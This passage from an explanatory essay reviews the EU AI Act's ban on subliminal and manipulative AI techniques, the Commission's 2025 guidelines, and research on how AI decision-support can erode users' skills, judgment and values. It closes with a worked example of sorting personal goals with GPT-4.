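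Zhong, O'Neill and Hoffmann offer an alternative in *Regulating AI* (2024). They keep "subliminal" for stimuli below the threshold of perception. In their view, manipulation distorts how people reach a judgment, while deception gives them false information. They too discuss Uber, but they classify its methods as manipulative. For example, the app lined up a driver's next ride before the current one had ended, which exploited people's tendency to continue what they are already doing.

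After Parliament's amendment, this is the tidier scheme, because "subliminal" no longer has to cover every hidden influence. But Zhong and colleagues don't strictly follow their own definition. One of their three subliminal techniques is conceptual priming, and their example is an experiment in which people exposed to words about old age then walked more slowly to the lift (later researchers failed to replicate it). The participants could see the words and were at most unaware of their effect, which is one of the kinds of unawareness in the Broad Definition.

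### The law since 2025

Bermúdez and colleagues were writing about a narrower ban than the one the EU adopted, because a conference accepted their paper in February 2023, four months before Parliament's vote. Four of them argued again for a broader definition in the Euractiv piece that September. The Act entered into force in August 2024, and its bans have applied since 2 February 2025.

| | Council draft, 2022 | Final Act |
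|---|---|---|
| Techniques | Subliminal | Subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive |
| Material distortion | Not explained | Appreciably impairs the ability to make an informed decision and leads to a different decision |
| Harm | Physical or psychological | Any significant harm |
| Highest fine for companies | €30 million or 6% of turnover | €35 million or 7% of turnover |

The new wording directly covers much of what the paper had tried to achieve by interpretation. The Act still doesn't define "subliminal techniques", but the European Commission does in its *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025). It describes them as techniques that can influence people without their being aware of the influence, "how it works, or its effects" on their decisions or on how they form values and opinions.

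This is almost the Broad Definition, with the same three kinds of unawareness in the same order. The main difference is that the technique only has to be capable of influencing people, whether or not that is its aim. The Commission doesn't cite the paper in this passage, so the similarity alone doesn't show that the paper influenced the guidelines.

The Commission's examples of subliminal techniques are mostly older ones, such as images flashed too quickly to notice and messages hidden under other sounds. The Commission classes personalised persuasion and the exploitation of cognitive biases as manipulative techniques, much as Zhong and colleagues do, but accepts that the categories overlap. It also reads material distortion broadly, as a substantial loss of the ability to make "informed and autonomous decisions", which is close to what Bermúdez and colleagues had proposed.

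The civil-rights group Liberties had asked the Commission for a wider definition of subliminal techniques and clear thresholds for harm. It got the wider definition, but the Commission left significant harm to case-by-case assessment. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* concludes that the threshold for the ban is high, and warns that effects on people's values and opinions may be too subjective a criterion to apply easily. The Commission also says authorities should interpret the bans narrowly because violations carry the highest fines.

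Uber's message would probably not be illegal on its own. It might well count as manipulative, since it exploits a known bias, but one more trip is not a significant harm. The guidelines allow authorities to consider cumulative effects, so the case against a system that regularly kept exhausted drivers on the road would be stronger.

The guidelines are not binding. Only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* (2025). National authorities enforce the bans, either on their own initiative or after a complaint. In July, McNeil (2026) reported in *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* that the Commission is adding 38 people to its AI Office to monitor AI companies. The risks the Commission listed include "harmful manipulation".

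On 2 December 2026, new bans took effect on AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. The text quoted in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) adds these bans as separate points and does not change Article 5(1)(a). No enforcement decisions under Article 5(1)(a) appear to have been reported, so the Commission's definition has not yet been tested in court.

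## Keeping people autonomous when AI supports their decisions

The AI Act's ban covers AI systems that distort people's behaviour in harmful ways. But AI can also weaken people's autonomy when they choose to use it and nobody is trying to mislead them. In *Autonomy by Design*, Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez (2025) ask how using an AI system's output as an input to a decision, known as AI decision-support, affects the person who decides. Most earlier research had focused on the people such decisions are about, such as job applicants or prisoners seeking parole.

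They limit their claims to autonomy within one field of skill. A radiologist who relies too heavily on AI might lose autonomy in reading scans but keep it everywhere else. Within each field, they distinguish competence, the abilities a person needs to decide and act well on their values, from authenticity, which requires those values to be the person's own. If a doctor wants to avoid unnecessary treatment but can't tell when an AI system's advice would lead to it, her competence has suffered. If months of using the system also made her care less about unnecessary treatment, without her noticing, her authenticity would have suffered too.

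The authors accept some loss of skill. Calculators have made people worse at mental arithmetic, which rarely matters, and a programmer who writes less code unaided may still produce better code with an AI assistant. The authors worry more about people losing good judgment and control over their values.

### Missing warning signs

People can usually tell when an ordinary tool isn't working. A broken shovel looks and feels wrong. Radiologists operating an MRI scanner pause the scan when they see a patient stop holding their breath, because they know the image will be inaccurate. AI systems rarely give such signs. An image-recognition system that relies too much on colour may mistake another bright yellow object for a banana, and its users can't see which features it relied on. The system's stated confidence is also unreliable, because tiny changes to an input can produce wildly wrong answers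 with high confidence.

Buijsman and colleagues explain the harm through metacognition, the monitoring and control of one's own thinking. Skilled people work intuitively while things go well and become more careful when something feels wrong. The skill model of self-control is similar in that Tom changed how he resisted the wine when he felt how much effort it took. If an AI system's wrong answers look just like its right ones, users don't feel the doubt that would make them more careful. Some then accept bad advice, while others distrust the system in general and reject good advice. Buijsman and colleagues cite studies that found both mistakes.

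Other researchers also treat metacognition as the weak point. *Performance and Metacognition Disconnect when Reasoning in Human-AI Interaction* (2024) warns that people who misjudge how well they are doing with AI may rely on it too much. In the abstract of his talk *Humans Out of the Loop*, Himmelreich (2026) argues that people mistake difficult cases for easy ones, so they ignore AI advice just when it would help them most. He concludes, more radically, that people who know this about themselves should commit in advance to following the AI, as Odysseus had himself tied to the mast.

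This is the kind of advance commitment that Bermúdez recommends against temptation, and a person could make it autonomously. But it makes sense only if the AI system is more reliable than the person in the cases the person misjudges. AI tends to be less reliable in cases unlike those in its training data, and these are the cases that most concern Buijsman and colleagues. So which advice is better depends on the field and the system. Committing in advance would also give people less practice at deciding for themselves, which leads to the second harm.

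### Losing skills, or never gaining them

When AI does part of a job, people may forget how to do that part. Financial professionals in a 2023 study by Wessel reported that as they relied more on AI, they knew less about their customers and how to do their tasks without it. In older research, auditors who had mostly worked with support systems did worse at audit tasks than equally experienced colleagues, and doctors became less confident in their own diagnoses.

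The authors distinguish losing knowledge and skill from "metacognitive deskilling", their term for losing confidence in one's judgment. The second is harder to establish, because a doctor who becomes less confident after working with a good AI system may simply have learned how often she is wrong. To show a loss of competence, researchers would have to find that her confidence had fallen below her ability.

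People may also fail to learn skills in the first place. In one experiment, an AI tool helped students give more specific and relevant feedback on each other's work. When the researchers removed it, the students wrote shorter and more generic comments. This shows that they depended on the tool, but Buijsman and colleagues acknowledge that the study did not measure long-term effects. They also report that some users of Replika, a companion chatbot, said they could no longer go for a walk without it. This dependence is worrying, though quite different from the professional decisions discussed in the rest of the paper.

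Evidence from 2025 points the same way but does not settle the question. Gerlich linked AI use to weaker critical thinking, and Kosmyna and colleagues found that students put much less cognitive effort into writing when they used a language model, though this does not show that they lost any skill. The effect probably also depends on the user. *Infringements of AI on Epistemic Autonomy* gives the hypothetical example of Agnes, who uses the writing assistant Grammarly at nine years old and later as a professional editor. As a child, she has little autonomy in the task, but as an editor she keeps most of it because she can judge the suggestions.

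### Unnoticed changes in values

People's values change throughout their lives, and most of these changes don't threaten authenticity. The authors propose, as a minimum condition, that the person must in principle be able to become aware of the change. Otherwise they can't judge whether it fits their central commitments. The Broad Definition of subliminal techniques is based on a similar concern about influences that people don't notice.

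Two experiments from 2023 provide the main evidence. Vicente and Matute asked participants to classify medical images, some of them with help from a biased AI system. Participants with AI help made more errors than those without it, and their errors followed the system's bias. They still made more errors in a second task without the system. Participants who trusted the system more made more errors.

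Jakesch and colleagues asked people to write posts about whether social media is good for society, using a writing assistant biased for or against it. The posts tended to follow the assistant's bias, and so did the opinions people gave afterwards. Only 10% of participants noticed the bias when it matched their existing opinion, compared with 30% when it contradicted their opinion.

These studies are now old, and current assistants may be more persuasive or less biased, so the percentages may no longer hold. More importantly, neither study clearly measured values. Misreading an image is a mistake of judgment, and someone can change their mind about social media without changing what they care about. People who fail to notice that an assistant is biased may still be able to notice that their own opinion has changed. The authors do say that they "postulate" lasting shifts in values, which seems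 suitably tentative.

They still have good reason to take the possibility seriously, because changed values are harder to detect and repair than lost skills. People can often regain a skill through practice, sometimes just by working without the AI system, but someone whose values have changed may no longer know which values were originally theirs. The authors think the risk is greatest for people outside the West, since studies have found that ChatGPT's answers tend to reflect American norms.

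### Defeaters and separate tasks

Buijsman and colleagues recommend making up for the missing warning signs with defeaters, which are pieces of information that give a user reason to doubt an AI output or to reach a different conclusion. They reject, for now, the more obvious remedy of making AI systems explain their answers, because in tests, popular explanation techniques didn't help users recognise wrong answers or predict what a system would do next.

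For example, software could warn users when a case is very unlike those in the training data. Other defeaters would supply facts that the system ignores. NarxCare predicts whether a patient who asks for opioids might be addicted, using the patient's whole history of medication purchases. That history can include painkillers for a pet. Doctors could correct for this if a second system highlighted prescriptions from vets, or if they could take the patient's explanation into account.

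The paper's labels for these types differ from those in standard epistemology. It calls reasons to doubt a system's reliability "undermining" and evidence for a different conclusion "undercutting". Epistemologists usually follow John Pollock, who called evidence for a contrary conclusion "rebutting" and kept "undercutting" for information that breaks the link between the evidence and the conclusion. The pet's painkillers are undercutting in Pollock's sense because they remove one reason for suspecting addiction without showing that the patient is free of it.

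The authors admit that they have no empirical evidence yet that defeaters help, so they are more generous to defeaters than to explanations, which also seemed promising until researchers tested them. Information may not be enough anyway, because doctors who prescribe more opioids than NarxCare advises risk being labelled overprescribers, losing their licence and even being prosecuted. A doctor might know that the painkillers were for a dog and still be afraid to prescribe.

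For this reason, the authors also want to change AI's role. They think people do badly when their main job is to correct the AI. Drivers who trust a self-driving car more take longer to react, and in one study, consultants' problem-solving was 23% worse when a language model wrote the first draft of their report. But drivers did not react more slowly when the system left them to drive and only gave them cues through the pedal and steering wheel.

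Their other example is a Swedish study of breast-cancer screening. Two radiologists normally check each scan. The researchers replaced one of them with an AI system that worked independently, and a patient went on to further assessment if either reader flagged a possible cancer. This saved a lot of time and made the screening more sensitive. The remaining radiologist read each scan without seeing the AI system's answer, so she practised her skill just as before.

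The radiologist and the AI system both looked for cancer in the same scans, although the authors describe the lesson as giving people and AI separate, complementary tasks. Doing the whole task herself, without seeing the AI's answer, protected her skill. By the paper's own definition, her reading did not involve AI decision-support. The example shows that hospitals can benefit from AI while radiologists keep their skills, but it doesn't show how to protect someone who needs the AI's advice to decide.

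### Training and friction

Some tasks are hard to divide between a person and an AI. For example, a programmer and a language model often have to work on the same code. For such tasks, the authors recommend regular practice without AI, similar to the training that pilots and doctors already do to maintain their skills. Practice matters most for beginners and for high-risk work. Engineers don't have to practise long division because calculators are very reliable and their serious failures are easy to spot, but AI systems are less reliable and their failures are harder to notice. The authors think people should still learn to code even if AI writes most of it, because they need to understand programs to diagnose problems. They don't know of any evidence on whether training would also help people notice when an AI system is failing.

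To protect authenticity, they propose "positive friction", design choices that interrupt the smooth use of a system and encourage people to reflect. For instance, a writing assistant could ask users to state their own view before it suggests any text. In theory, this reflection makes people more likely to notice a shift in their values and decide whether to accept it.

The evidence for this is limited. De Jong (2026), in *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement*, notes that prompts to reflect have shown promise in reducing overreliance and improving decisions. However, researchers have mostly tested them in single sessions, and skill loss and changes in values would take much longer.

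Friction can also reduce the autonomy it is supposed to protect. An experienced doctor who has to answer a reflective question before every prescription has less control over how she works, and she may start clicking through the questions without reading them. If she has to justify herself only when she rejects the AI's advice, she also has an incentive to accept it. This objection is strongest against frequent, compulsory prompts. Prompts that professionals can adjust, or that appear only when there is a specific reason for doubt, would leave them more discretion. But people who can switch a prompt off may do so when they most need it, much as Himmelreich's overconfident decision-makers ignore advice.

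The authors combine friction with a proposal that AI systems should adapt to each user's values, so that users don't drift towards the system's. They recognise that this could threaten privacy and increase bias. It might also make the system's remaining influence harder to notice, since Jakesch's participants were less likely to detect the assistant's bias when it agreed with them.

### Are better uncertainty estimates enough?

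R. Sass published a commentary, *Meta-cognitive competence and AI-assisted decision-making* (2025), in the same journal as the paper. Sass recommended better uncertainty estimates and explanations, along with professional training in how to interpret them, so that users would understand how uncertain an output was and know when to think harder about it.

In *The Role of Digital Literacy in Maintaining Autonomy in AI Decision-Support* (October 2025), Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez agree that this could help but think it puts too much of the burden on users. Someone who has spent hours watching a mostly reliable system may not be alert enough to respond to a warning, and an employer who rewards quick decisions makes this worse. They therefore want designers to give people enough meaningful work to stay engaged. They admit that nobody yet knows whether users would ignore uncertainty warnings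 in this way.

A later experiment weakly supports their doubts about literacy. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026) compared a chatbot with a graphical dashboard as decision support for industrial tasks, and found no consistent evidence that people's data literacy affected how much they benefited from either. But general data literacy is different from the specific training that Sass proposed, and the paper recommends more task-specific measures for future research.

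The reply also suggests using uncertainty as a filter, so that an AI system decides the cases it is confident about and leaves the others to people. This would keep people working on cases that need them. But the authors had already pointed out that AI systems can be confidently wrong. With a filter, people would not see those cases, so accurate uncertainty estimates matter more than they do in Sass's proposal.

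### A worked example: sorting personal goals

As a practical example of dividing work between people and AI, *Autonomy by Design* cites a text-analysis tutorial that Bermúdez wrote with his poverty project's team. The tutorial, *An AI-powered research assistant in the lab* (Carmona-Díaz, Jiménez-Leal and colleagues, 2026), demonstrates the method on 3,183 goals that 1,759 people in Colombia hoped to achieve in the coming months. Its 2025 preprint counts 3,185 goals.

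The method has eight steps. The team used GPT-4, an older OpenAI model.

| Step | Who did it in the example |
|---|---|
| 1. Write the instructions | Researchers |
| 2. Propose categories | GPT-4 |
| 3. Evaluate the categories | Research assistants and language models; researchers decided what to do |
| 4. Revise the instructions if necessary | Skipped |
| 5. Adjust the categories | Researchers |
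| 6. Test them on a sample | GPT-4 and two research assistants |
| 7. Resolve disagreements | Researchers and assistants |
| 8. Sort all the goals | GPT-4, with brief checks by researchers |

GPT-4 first proposed 11 categories. The researchers merged language learning with education and combined two categories about work, which left nine. GPT-4 and the two assistants then independently sorted 150 goals. GPT-4 did this five times, and the team kept a score only if it appeared at least three times. The three coders had an overall agreement of 0.824, measured by an intraclass correlation, where 1 is perfect agreement. After the team added more detailed rules, overall agreement on a new sample was almost the same, at 0.827.

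GPT-4 took about 10 hours to sort all the goals, and the team estimates that people would have needed more than 80. Neither figure includes the work of designing and testing the categories. Career goals were the most common, at 21.4%.

The preprint says the method lets researchers keep "meaningful human control", and they do control the decisions that shape the results, such as what the categories mean. But several steps allow a language model to replace the human evaluators or coders, so another team could follow the tutorial with much less human judgment than this team used. In the last step, people did little more than check the AI's work, which is the role that *Autonomy by Design* warns against. The risk is small when a mistake means one misclassified goal among thousands. Still, the tutorial measures agreement and time saved, not whether researchers who use the method stay good at interpreting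 what people write.

Bermúdez has also said he plans to classify the mental harms that AI can cause and to develop tools for checking designs. He doesn't appear to have published either yet. The closest published work is the series of checks for designers in the 2023 paper on subliminal techniques.
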